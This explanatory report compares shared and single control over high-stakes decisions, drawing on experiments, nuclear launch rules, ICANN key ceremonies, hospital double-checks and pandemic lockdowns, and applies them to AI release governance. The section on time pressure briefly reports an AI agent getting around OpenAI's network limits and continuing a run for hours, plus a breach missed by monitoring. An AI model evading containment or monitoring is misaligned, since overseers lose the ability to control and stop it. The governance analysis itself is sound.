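Researchers can isolate the effect of believing that one's vote changes nothing by keeping every choice secret, which removes the fear of public blame. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people, mainly students, a choice between receiving 10 euros and saving the life of a mouse. Of these, 124 decided alone, and for each one who took the money, the experimenters gassed one healthy young mouse.

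The other 128 chose simultaneously in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Anyone who voted to kill received 10 euros, and one such vote killed all eight mice. The participants had watched a video of mice dying in this way. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent chose to kill a mouse, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups, and all the groups' mice died. Falk and colleagues found a similar pattern among another 481 people, who could keep 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if one person kept the money, the whole group's donation was lost. In some of these groups, people chose in turn and could see what earlier members had done.

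| Choice | Selfish when alone | Selfish in groups choosing at once | Selfish in groups choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | About 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation in which 10 euros is worth 1, *c* is how much a person minds the death of the eight mice on the same scale, and *p* is the chance that the other seven people all refuse to kill. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*, because the mice will certainly die. Refusing is worth 0 if the other seven also refuse and −*c* if any of them does not, which averages −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is therefore better whenever *c* is below 1/*p*.

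For example, someone who minds the deaths as much as losing 50 euros has a *c* of 5. She would refuse if the decision were hers alone, because *p* would be 1. In a group, she would take the money if she thought there was less than a 20 percent chance that all the others would refuse.

The participants' answers fit this account. People who thought their own choice was likely to decide the outcome were much less willing to kill. Participants might have reported convenient beliefs to excuse themselves, but 87 outsiders who predicted the results of the charity experiment gave similar estimates. Both groups greatly overestimated how likely one person's choice was to matter. With 41.4 percent refusing to kill, the chance that seven others would all refuse was only about 0.2 percent (0.414⁷), yet about half the participants put it above 10 percent. People with more accurate estimates would probably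 have killed more often, as the second round of the charity experiment suggests.

Even among participants who were sure their choice would make no difference to the mice, 17.9 percent turned down the money.

People also make this excuse outside the laboratory. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief. He added that this did not excuse him. An AI developer that expects a rival to publish a similar model anyway can reason the same way.

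### If all eight had to agree

The voting rule accounted for more of the deaths than the change in behaviour did. If group members had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, all eight would have refused less than 1 percent of the time (0.54⁸), so nearly all the mice would still have died. If killing had instead required all eight votes, the mice would have died only 1.4 percent of the time (0.586⁸), even with 58.6 percent of members in favour.

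Under that second rule, any one refusal would have decided the outcome, so nobody could have claimed that refusing was pointless. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against letting any one of several people release a model than against requiring them all to agree. The closest parallel to the experiment in AI is a group of companies that can each publish dangerous model weights.

However, people who must all agree have a different excuse, that somebody else will refuse. Suppose killing requires all eight votes, but each person earns 10 euros for voting to kill, whatever the others do. A woman who minds the deaths as much as losing 50 euros thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other seven will all vote to kill. She therefore expects her vote to do 5 euros' worth of harm on average, less than the 10 euros she earns, so she votes to kill. This excuse becomes weaker as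 more people use it, because each additional vote to kill makes hers more likely to be decisive. In the real experiment, by contrast, each additional vote to kill made everyone else's refusal less likely to matter.

The excuse disappears if the experimenters pay the 10 euros only when the mice die. A participant's vote then brings about both the money and the deaths or neither, so she should choose as she would alone. A director whose shares will rise only if the company releases a model is in roughly the same position. But a director who votes yes to stay on good terms with the chief executive benefits whether or not the model is released, and may count on a colleague to refuse. People can also become careless when they know that someone else will check their work, because they hope that person will catch any mistakes.

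### Bribing two officials

Many organisations require two people to approve a contract or payment, on the theory that two people are harder to bribe than one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. Some played firms that could send money to an official. An official who accepted could do the firm a favour, which earned the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

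In half the sessions, two officials decided together, and either could block the deal. When one official decided, a quarter of the possible deals succeeded. If two equally corruptible officials had decided independently, only about 6 percent would have succeeded (0.25²). The actual rate with two officials was 47 percent when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it.

The vetoes failed because the officials influenced each other. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. Schikora found that arguments about profit dominated these discussions and crowded out concern for others. The pairs were also better at seeing that they would earn more over the ten rounds by returning the firm's favours. Either official could stop a deal, so a belief that refusing was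 pointless cannot explain the result. Sharing the guilt may have made it easier to agree, but Schikora did not measure guilt.

Other experiments gave mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when receiving them, but German women were less corrupt in groups. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a two-person rule for those offering the bribe. The rule made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

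Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* suggests that the results may differ because the pairs could talk to each other in the experiments where corruption rose. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in whether the second person was added to the side giving the bribe or the side taking it. A stronger test would change only whether the pair could talk.

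These findings matter most for AI reviewers who deal with the same developer repeatedly. Two employees of a testing firm might learn together that lenient reports bring in more business, much as the paired officials learned to cooperate with the briber. Organisations that fight corruption also recommend rotating staff, which would interrupt such relationships. A board that approves a single training run has less opportunity to form such a relationship with outsiders, although its members may have years to form one with the chief executive.

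### Votes, reasons and named owners

Falk and colleagues conclude that organisations should give individuals clear responsibility for decisions. Companies could do this by recording each person's vote, requiring written reasons or naming an owner for each decision. None of the experiments above tested these remedies directly, so the case for them is mostly inference.

Recorded votes would let outsiders see who approved a release, and Powell and Whitten's results suggest that people hold decision-makers to account more often when they can see who was responsible. But publishing the votes would expose a lone director who refused. A company could reduce this danger by giving the record to an independent body at once and publishing it some years later. It could also record two votes, one before any discussion and the final one. If a director changed from no to yes, investigators could ask why.

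However, recording votes does not make each vote matter more. If any one of five people can release a model, the four who refuse will have their refusal on record, but the fifth can still release it. Companies have to change the decision rule to solve that problem.

Written reasons make some excuses harder to use. A director who approved a release only because the others were going to approve it would have to admit this or invent a better argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues want written answers to safety warnings for a similar reason. Schikora's officials also wrote reasons to each other, but only their partners read them, and the reasons were often about profit. Written reasons probably help more when someone outside the group will read them. Each director would also need to write separately, because six signatures under a lawyer's text would reveal little about what any of them thought.

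The best evidence on named owners comes from the charity groups whose members chose in turn. Of the people who chose first, 43.3 percent were selfish, which is not statistically different from the 39.7 percent among people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues suggest that being the first to destroy the donation identified a person strongly with the loss. But in the second round, after half of the first movers had spared the donation and a later person had destroyed it anyway, 76.7 percent were selfish. Being identifiable soon stopped restraining people when others could undo their good choice, so an owner needs the power to refuse without being overruled.

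Naming the person who proposes a release would also fit the way people already assign blame. PoliSciData's *Why Voters Blame Finance Ministers* reports experiments in which people often assigned responsibility for a collective decision to whoever had the power to propose it. But a company could name a safety officer as the owner while leaving the decision to the chief executive. The officer would then take the blame for releases they had no power to prevent.

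One way to combine an owner with shared control is to make each approver responsible for a different question. One person might certify the tests for cyberattacks, another the security of the weights and a third the plan for withdrawing the model, and the owner could not release it until all three had signed. Investigators could then trace a failure to the person who had certified that part. However, only one person would check for each danger, so the others might not catch that person's mistake.

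## Do multi-key arrangements work as independent checks?

A company can require three people to approve a release, but an executive who controls the computers can ignore the rule. A multi-key arrangement prevents this by making an action technically impossible until enough key-holders take part. Armed forces, banks and internet engineers have used these arrangements for years, but built them mainly to stop thieves and rogue insiders. It is less clear that they can stop a bad decision by the person in charge.

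### Authority to decide and ability to act

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nine nuclear-armed countries control their weapons. It distinguishes the authority to order a strike from the ability to carry it out. A president may have the authority but be unable to fire a missile personally, while a launch officer has a key but is not allowed to turn it without an order. Requiring two officers to act together prevents either from firing alone, but the authority to order the strike can still belong to one person.

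An AI company could have the same arrangement. If two engineers must each enter a code before anyone can publish a model's weights, neither can publish them without the other knowing. But if both have to obey the chief executive, the chief executive alone still controls the decision.

Lewis and Tertrais found that countries use the phrase "two-man rule" for different arrangements. Some require two people to physically act together. Others require a second official, sometimes one who reports to a different superior, to verify the order. In a third kind, two chains of command send separate orders, for example one for missiles and one for warheads. In France, a unit of the gendarmerie that reports to the defence minister's office usually helps to verify any order to use nuclear weapons. The gendarmes are independent of the crews who would fire, but their job is to confirm that the order came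 from the president and that the crews follow it exactly, not to check the president's judgement.

### What American launch officers can refuse

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer describes a network of perhaps 250 ground, air and space systems that support this authority.

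This arrangement began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons* that the 1945 directive to drop the atomic bombs cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, but not of President Truman. That August, Truman took control of any further use, probably in part because others had done so much of the planning without him. Later safeguards also aimed to prevent unauthorised launches. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that today's reformers worry instead about an unwise first strike by the president.

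To order a strike, the president contacts a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code. Officers there encode the order in a message of about 150 characters, which they can send within a minute. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew checks the message against a sealed card from its safe, and both officers turn their keys at the appointed time. This counts as one vote, and votes from two crews are enough to launch the missiles.

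A launch therefore requires two of the five crews, and both officers in each of those crews must turn their keys. As Knight-Boyle notes, six officers could refuse without stopping the launch, because two full crews could remain. Four officers could stop it, but only if they belonged to four different crews. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, at least two would still turn their keys 81 percent of the time. The low threshold also means that two crews could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed the other three, which serves the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

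The crews also have little basis for refusing. They are underground, know almost nothing about why the president gave the order, and presume it is lawful. They must disobey an unlawful order, but the punishment for disobeying a lawful one can be up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. An officer with doubts but no evidence therefore has a strong reason to turn the key.

Senior officers at the command centres know more. General Robert Kehler, who once led the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike without warning, these officers would ask what was happening and bring in other advisers. The Congressional Research Service similarly expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Such questions are a real check, but they take time, and the president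 might have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were on the way. Greg Weaver, who also has experience of the system, told Knight-Boyle that he sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war.

Two officials tried to add their own check on the president's nuclear orders. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then the country's top military adviser, asked officers to call him if such an order came. Neither man had a veto, and the officers had no duty to follow these instructions. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

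### Two offices, one person

Most other nuclear powers also give the final decision to one leader, though some expect that leader to consult. The table shows the arrangements at the time of Lewis and Tertrais's survey. Several entries are uncertain because governments keep the details secret.

| Country | Who can order nuclear use | Who else may take part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers, without a veto |
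| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff, possibly with codes of their own |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials who authenticate the order |
| France | President | Head of the president's military office, who reportedly enters a code |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by the country's leader | Possibly the top party committee |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister |
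| India | Prime minister | A council of ministers and the national security adviser |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and military chiefs | Majority vote if there is no consensus |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Unknown |

A second key adds no independent check if one person holds both keys. In Israel, the prime minister was also the defence minister when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, so a rule requiring both to agree might have required only one person. Pakistan addressed this problem by having a deputy take a ministry's seat on the committee if the prime minister also held that ministry.

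Pakistan came closest to real collective control. In 2003 its committee agreed in principle to decide unanimously, although a majority could decide if the members failed to agree. The committee had five politicians and four military chiefs, and the general who managed the weapons also attended. Lewis and Tertrais inferred that the officers held a majority, but they list at most five officers, the same as the number of politicians.

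In November 2025, Pakistan changed its constitution and military laws. The army chief also became chief of the defence forces, ranking above the heads of the navy and air force, who had been his equals. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) adds that he gained full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. The Express Tribune reported that the government abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had held one of the committee's military seats. A new general oversees the nuclear command. Under the bill published by the National Assembly of Pakistan, the prime minister appoints him on the army chief's recommendation. He reports through the army's chain of command, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. However many members vote on the committee, its officers now have less freedom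 to disagree with the army chief.

Sharing launch authority does not seem to make a country's threats less believable. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take the more collective systems less seriously, and they suggest that every nuclear power might deliberate before a strike when a surprise attack is unlikely. But nobody has tested these systems in a nuclear war, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* notes that little systematic work compares the proposals for reform.

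### The third officer on B-59

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. On 27 October, American ships surrounded one submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature on board had passed 50°C, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with the outside world.

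Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team on board, gave the best-known account. He recalled that Savitsky, the captain, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while B-59 was still submerged. In most retellings, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, then refused to consent and persuaded Savitsky to surface. But Isachenkov, in an Associated Press report on the book containing Orlov's recollections, wrote that Savitsky controlled his own anger.

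Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky panicked and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

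The National Security Archive (2022) took this version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Two officers who served on B-59 support parts of it, but they did not see the exchange on the tower either. Arkhipov did see it, but in a 1997 talk he said only that the captain could have dived and wrongly concluded that he was under attack. He never mentioned his own role. Both versions may be true. The magazine Peace News points out that Orlov and the two officers all describe an order to ready the torpedo under water, which Savitsky then cancelled.

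The sources also disagree about whether Arkhipov's consent was necessary. Peace News states that Savitsky needed the agreement of Arkhipov and the political officer, but gives no source. The Past, a history magazine, reports that the other three submarines needed the approval of two officers and B-59 needed three. The National Security Archive describes instructions given only to the captains, and its summary of Arkhipov's talk implies that a captain at war was free to use his weapons.

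So it is unproven that B-59 had a formal three-person rule. If it did, that was only because Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. His rank may have mattered more than any rule, since a junior officer would have found it harder to call the captain back.

In the account that places the events on the surface, Arkhipov could also see signals that Savitsky could not, and the blocked stairway gave him time to use that information. In the account that places them under water, both men heard the same explosions, so only Arkhipov's judgement could have made the difference. A single near miss cannot show how often a second officer would have gone along with the captain. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

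### Three of seven keys to the internet

The internet's naming system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers use digital signatures to check that nobody has forged an answer, and these signatures all depend on one master key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

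About four times a year, ICANN holds a "key ceremony" at one of the sites and broadcasts it online. The participants use the master key to sign the working keys for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries who do not work for ICANN, and at least three must take part to activate the device. Each volunteer has the key to a deposit box containing a smart card, but the boxes are inside a safe that only ICANN's staff can open. Normally, neither group can use the master key without the other. Another seven people hold parts of a recovery key, and five of them could help restore the master key from a backup.

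Requiring only three of the seven volunteers allows for absences. If each volunteer independently had a 70 percent chance of being able to travel, at least three would arrive 97 percent of the time. If the rule required all seven, the ceremony could go ahead only 8 percent of the time.

In February 2020, the lock on a safe in California failed, and ICANN had to postpone its key-signing ceremony for four days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Spare key-holders could not help, because everyone depended on the same safe. The delay did no harm, since the existing signatures were valid for weeks more.

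Then the pandemic kept almost all the volunteers at home at the same time, which a calculation based on independent absences would not predict. For the April ceremony, several volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags. A small team of staff used them while the volunteers watched by video, and signed enough working keys for nine months. The naming system kept running, but for that ceremony the staff held everything they needed to use the master key. The volunteers could have seen and reported any misuse but not physically prevented it. An AI company that let its staff use absent directors' keys in an emergency would likewise remove the directors' veto at a time when they might most want it.

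The comparison with AI is also limited because the volunteers mainly check that the staff follow a published script, and they seldom face a disputed decision. A director deciding whether a model is safe has no such script.

### Several signatures on the same false information

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Several authorised people had to approve the transfer, and all of them did, because it looked routine on their screens. The thieves had tampered with the information that the signers relied on.

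None of the signers had to be dishonest or lose a key for this to happen. Their errors were correlated, so a second source of information would have been better protection than another signature.

### A second nurse and an extra guard

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous medicine before a patient receives it. In an Australian trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one of them checked and 2.12 when two did. That is a fall of 29 percent, much less than two independent checks should achieve if each nurse catches most mistakes.

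Douglass and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2018 simulation by planting two errors. Every pair of nurses noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of nurses checking alone. Only 33 percent of pairs and 9 percent of single nurses noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, an error that required a calculation to find. The experiment was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that a second person helps most when the mistake is easy to see.

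In hospitals, the second check of a drug dose is rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer before checking it. These required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Doses that nurses chose to double-check when the rules didn't require it had fewer errors, perhaps because those nurses were paying more attention or had a particular reason for concern. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little good evidence to say whether double-checking works in general.

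Extra checks can also do harm. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan gave three reasons why hiring more guards might not make nuclear facilities safer. An additional guard might be working with thieves, each guard might rely on the others to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks.

The first danger grows with the number of guards. If each has a 1 percent chance of being a traitor, the chance that at least one of ten is a traitor is about 10 percent. Hiring more guards therefore makes theft more likely if any one of them can open the vault. If opening it takes three keys, one traitor cannot do it alone, but he can still tell outsiders how the alarms work. Sagan's other two reasons apply however many keys the vault needs. For instance, a chief executive may attempt a riskier release because three people have approved it.

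### Keys to model weights

AI companies already use multi-key arrangements to protect their model weights. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic recommended that nobody should have permanent access to the most critical systems. Employees would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic listed two-person authorisation for access to weights among the stricter protections it introduced for its models in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage holding its weights required approval from more than one person.

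These measures make theft harder because a spy inside the company, or a hacker who has taken over an employee's account, would need a second person to approve the request. The second person does not need to be an expert on AI risk. It may be enough to notice that a colleague has no reason to copy a whole model in the middle of the night.

Multi-key arrangements offer little protection against a reckless release. When a company sells access to a model, the weights stay on its own servers, so nobody has to request a copy to launch the product. Publishing the weights would require access to them, but an approver who knew the chief executive had ordered it would see a legitimate business reason to grant it. Like a launch officer, the approver can confirm the order is genuine but has no recognised right to judge whether it is wise. Neither company's description gives these approvers a vote on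 releases.

### When an extra key helps

A key-holder can stop a bad decision only by noticing the problem and then refusing. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a dangerous model and needs three employees to turn their keys. Each has a 60 percent chance of noticing the danger and, if they notice it, a 30 percent chance of risking their job by refusing. Each therefore has an 18 percent chance of refusing. If they act independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 45 percent.

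| Arrangement | Chance that someone blocks the release |
|---|---|
| Three key-holders who fear for their jobs | 45% |
| Six key-holders who fear for their jobs | 70% |
| Three key-holders, 90% of whom refuse if they notice the danger | 90% |

Protecting the three key-holders from punishment therefore does more good than doubling their number. A company could appoint them for fixed terms and let only an outside body dismiss them. It could also treat a refusal as a reason to review the evidence, so that a key-holder who refuses does not have to prove the model is dangerous.

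Giving the keyholders different employers would also help, because a chief executive cannot dismiss someone who works elsewhere. But outsiders usually know less than employees, and a testing firm that wants another contract may fear the company almost as much as the company's own staff do. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules can be changed only with signatures from several states. Those signers would be more independent, because officials of rival governments do not depend on one another for their jobs, but the same monitoring report could still mislead them all.

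Key-holders therefore also need separate information. One could run some of the tests herself, and another could interview the researchers who had objected. Each should record a judgement before hearing the others', unlike the nurses who already knew their colleague's answer. If the three employees in the example all relied on one report, they would either all notice the danger or all miss it. The chance of a refusal could then be no higher than 60 percent, even if they were fully protected from punishment.

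Finally, key-holders need time to examine the evidence. Kehler's questions to a president would be useful only if no missiles were approaching. A company planning a release can usually provide that time by giving key-holders the evidence days before they must decide. If they first see it at the decision meeting, they can do little more than confirm that the chief executive wants to go ahead.

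## Which structures work under time pressure?

A key-holder who needs days to examine the evidence is of little use in an emergency that lasts an hour. But waiting for people to agree is only one cause of a slow response. People may also be slow to notice the danger or to carry out a decision. The number of decision-makers mainly affects the time it takes to agree, so putting one person in charge does little to reduce these other delays.

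When an AI agent got around OpenAI's network limits in September 2026, a person saw the alarm within 18 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. It continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A single decision-maker could have saved time only if the staff spent those hours arguing. They may instead have been trying to stop the run, or have believed that it had already stopped.

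Detection took much longer in the Hugging Face incident. Despite early signs of trouble, OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Even a small committee could not have responded to the breach before then. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

### Who locked down first

We can learn little about speed from laboratory experiments, because Blinder and Morgan measured how much evidence their groups used, not how long they took. The best comparison comes from spring 2020, when governments worldwide had to respond to the same new virus within a few weeks.

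Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, found that governments with more veto players did not impose lockdowns later, even though vetoes might be expected to slow emergency decisions. While infections were rising steeply, central governments met little opposition and set aside the usual checks. Veto players had a strong influence only afterwards, when governments were lifting the restrictions. These countries came close to the mixed position on starting and stopping, though nobody had planned it.

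*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) found a similar result in a study of up to 31 European countries. It measured how fast each government responded by the number of confirmed cases in the country when it closed the schools or ordered a national lockdown, with fewer cases meaning a faster response. Coalitions with more parties were not significantly slower, and neither were minority governments or countries whose parliament had two chambers. But countries that gave more power to their regions had more cases by the time they acted.

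Sharing power between levels of government may cause more delay than sharing it within a cabinet because regions have their own officials, data and legal powers. Ministers who agree on a lockdown can order a single civil service to carry it out, but a federal government may have to persuade its states first and then rely on them to act. In AI, the directors of one company resemble a cabinet, while several companies or countries trying to jointly halt training are more like a federation.

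Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, compared 26 European democracies using a daily index of how strict their restrictions were, from 0 to 100. Coalitions were about as strict as single-party governments between 25 March and 9 May 2020, but less strict between October 2020 and May 2021. The estimates for the later period imply that a coalition of two equal parties would eventually have settled about 10 points below a single-party government, at a time when the average was 67. The 10-point gap is a rough estimate because it comes from projecting very small daily changes far ahead.

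Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons for the change. In the first wave, nobody knew which milder measures would work, and voters rallied behind their governments almost regardless of what they did, so opposition parties had little to gain from objecting. For instance, Belgium's minority government made a deal with the opposition, and a Dutch opposition politician temporarily became health minister. By the autumn, people had seen several countries try different policies, and many were tired of restrictions.

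In Tsebelis's terms, doing nothing had become so bad that every veto player preferred a lockdown, so the vetoes caused no delay. An AI emergency might produce the same agreement if the harm were as visible as the overcrowded hospitals of northern Italy. If the only evidence is a disputed test result, the response may be more like the decisions made in the second winter.

### Democracies, doctors and regions

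*Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) compared 188 countries and found that democracies imposed lockdowns faster than autocracies. This counts against one argument for unitary control, that rulers with fewer constraints can act sooner. One possible reason for the finding is that officials in an autocracy are more afraid to report bad news, so the ruler may lose more time waiting to hear of the danger than he saves by deciding alone.

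Within Europe, however, Toshkov and colleagues found that countries with more political freedom responded more slowly. Both results can be true, because nearly all the European countries were democracies, and comparing them tells us little about how democracies differ from dictatorships. The measure may also have affected the result, since a country that tests more people will have more confirmed cases on any given day and so appear slower. But the study found mostly similar patterns when it used the number of days since the first case instead.

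The two studies also seem to conflict on health ministers with medical training. In one of the European estimates, countries with such a minister had about 73 percent fewer cases when they closed schools. Worldwide, countries with a doctor in that job were less likely to impose a lockdown. Closing schools is a milder step than a lockdown, and the European effect was statistically clear only for schools. Hallerberg and Wehner suggest that a minister with medical training may have helped a hesitant leader justify waiting.

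Results about political parties are less reliable. Jahn found that left-wing governments imposed faster and tougher lockdowns, Toshkov and colleagues found that right-wing governments acted faster, and Plümper and Neumayer found no clear difference in the first wave. Small samples probably explain some of this disagreement. Toshkov and colleagues had about 30 countries, so they had to test most factors one at a time. The countries also watched and copied one another.

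The finding that coalitions did not delay the first response is more consistent, but Plümper and Neumayer's data are a weak test of it. Most of Europe's lockdowns had already begun by 25 March, so their first-wave data measure how strict the restrictions were, not how quickly governments imposed them. Plümper and Neumayer also cite research that found federalism had little effect, because almost every federation centralised its decisions at first.

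### When a quick decision is a bad one

For most of the pandemic, responding earlier was probably better, but the countries that seemed best prepared often responded late. Toshkov and colleagues found that a European government that scored one standard deviation higher on effectiveness had almost three times as many cases when it closed its schools, or about twice as many after they accounted for wealth, hospital beds and the date of the first case. They suggest that high capacity gave governments false confidence, while poorer countries knew that their hospitals could not cope. An AI company that trusts its own monitoring may similarly wait longer before it stops a worrying run.

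Deaths measure the quality of a crisis response better than speed does, but they are harder to compare. In *Policy performance in crisis*, Shafi and Mallinson (2025) studied Covid-19 cases and deaths in 80 countries in 2020. The number of parties in parliament made no significant difference, but federal countries had about seven times as many deaths as centralised ones, after allowing for population density and the share of people over 65. They argue that quarrels between parties slow only policymaking, while federalism also slows implementation.

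This explanation is plausible, but the sevenfold difference is probably misleading. Shafi and Mallinson give the United States 351 deaths per thousand people, which would be more than a third of the population. The country recorded about 351,000 deaths that year, so the figures appear to be totals in thousands, not rates. If their estimates use the same figures, federations may look worse mainly because many of them have large populations. India ranks among the three worst countries, although its recorded deaths per person were about a tenth of America's.

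Concentrated power can also produce a fast decision that nobody has prepared for. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a national lockdown on the evening of 24 March 2020, and it began less than four hours later. Millions of migrant workers lost their jobs and had no way to get home. A few days of consultation with the states might have led to some additional infections, but it could also have given officials time to arrange trains and food.

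A leader with few constraints may also decide to do little. *Institutions and the politics of agency in COVID-19 response* (Greer, Fonseca and colleagues, 2022) examines India, Brazil and the United States, whose leaders all played down the virus and lifted restrictions earlier than most experts advised. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed his health minister in April 2020. The next minister disagreed with Bolsonaro about treatment guidelines and resigned within a month. His replacement, an army general, accepted the changes to the guidelines. State governments tried to make up for these failures but lacked the money and equipment.

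Greer and colleagues chose three countries that had suffered badly, so their cases cannot show how often concentrated power fails. New Zealand also has a centralised state, but Shafi and Mallinson describe its response as effective. This contrast fits the earlier evidence that unchecked leaders tend to produce more extreme results, both good and bad.

Stronger emergency powers do not seem to save lives in natural disasters either. In 2022 research, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries by how much their constitutions favour the executive in an emergency. Among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected the opposite. They thought the most likely reason was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

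However, countries do not choose their constitutions at random. A country with weak public services and a history of unrest might both give its president sweeping emergency powers and lose more people in an earthquake. A constitution's wording is also a poor guide to how quickly officials sent out rescue teams. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, so their results are stronger evidence against extra emergency powers than against a single executive.

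### Six months in Rome

In the Roman Republic, two consuls normally shared command, but in a crisis one of them, usually at the Senate's request, could name a dictator who outranked them both. The dictator had to step down once he had finished his task, and after six months at the latest. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, rescued a surrounded army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The story is partly legend, and Livy wrote it down more than four centuries later.

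Roman consuls did not normally name themselves dictator, so a consul who declared an emergency gave the power to somebody else. That removed one reason to exaggerate the danger. An AI company could copy this by letting its head of security declare an emergency that gives temporary powers to a different executive.

The Romans also tried dividing the emergency command. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army in 217 BC, they made Fabius Maximus dictator. He avoided battle, which was unpopular, and the citizens voted to give his deputy, Minucius, equal authority. The two men split the army. Minucius soon led his half into a trap, and Fabius had to rescue him. Supporters of unitary control can cite this example, but neither commander could veto the other's decision to fight, so the bolder man decided when half the army would go into battle.

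The six-month limit on Roman dictators held for about three centuries. Then Sulla captured Rome with his own army and became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The limit had worked only while other Romans were strong enough to enforce it. Likewise, a chief executive given emergency powers for thirty days would have to give them up only if someone else could cut off their access to the AI when the thirty days ended.

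### OpenAI's August pause

When OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August 2026, its largest planned run was still on hold, which suggests that OpenAI had postponed that run rather than interrupted it.

OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down, without saying whether Altman, the board or a committee made the decision. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. This shows that he supported the pause, but not that he could have imposed it alone or that anyone else could have blocked it. The pause is therefore poor evidence for either single or shared control.

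The speed of the decision is also uncertain. OpenAI described its first restrictions after the Hugging Face incident as immediate, but it gave no starting date for the training pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August. That was at least three days before OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. So OpenAI probably did not wait for a formal finding before pausing training.

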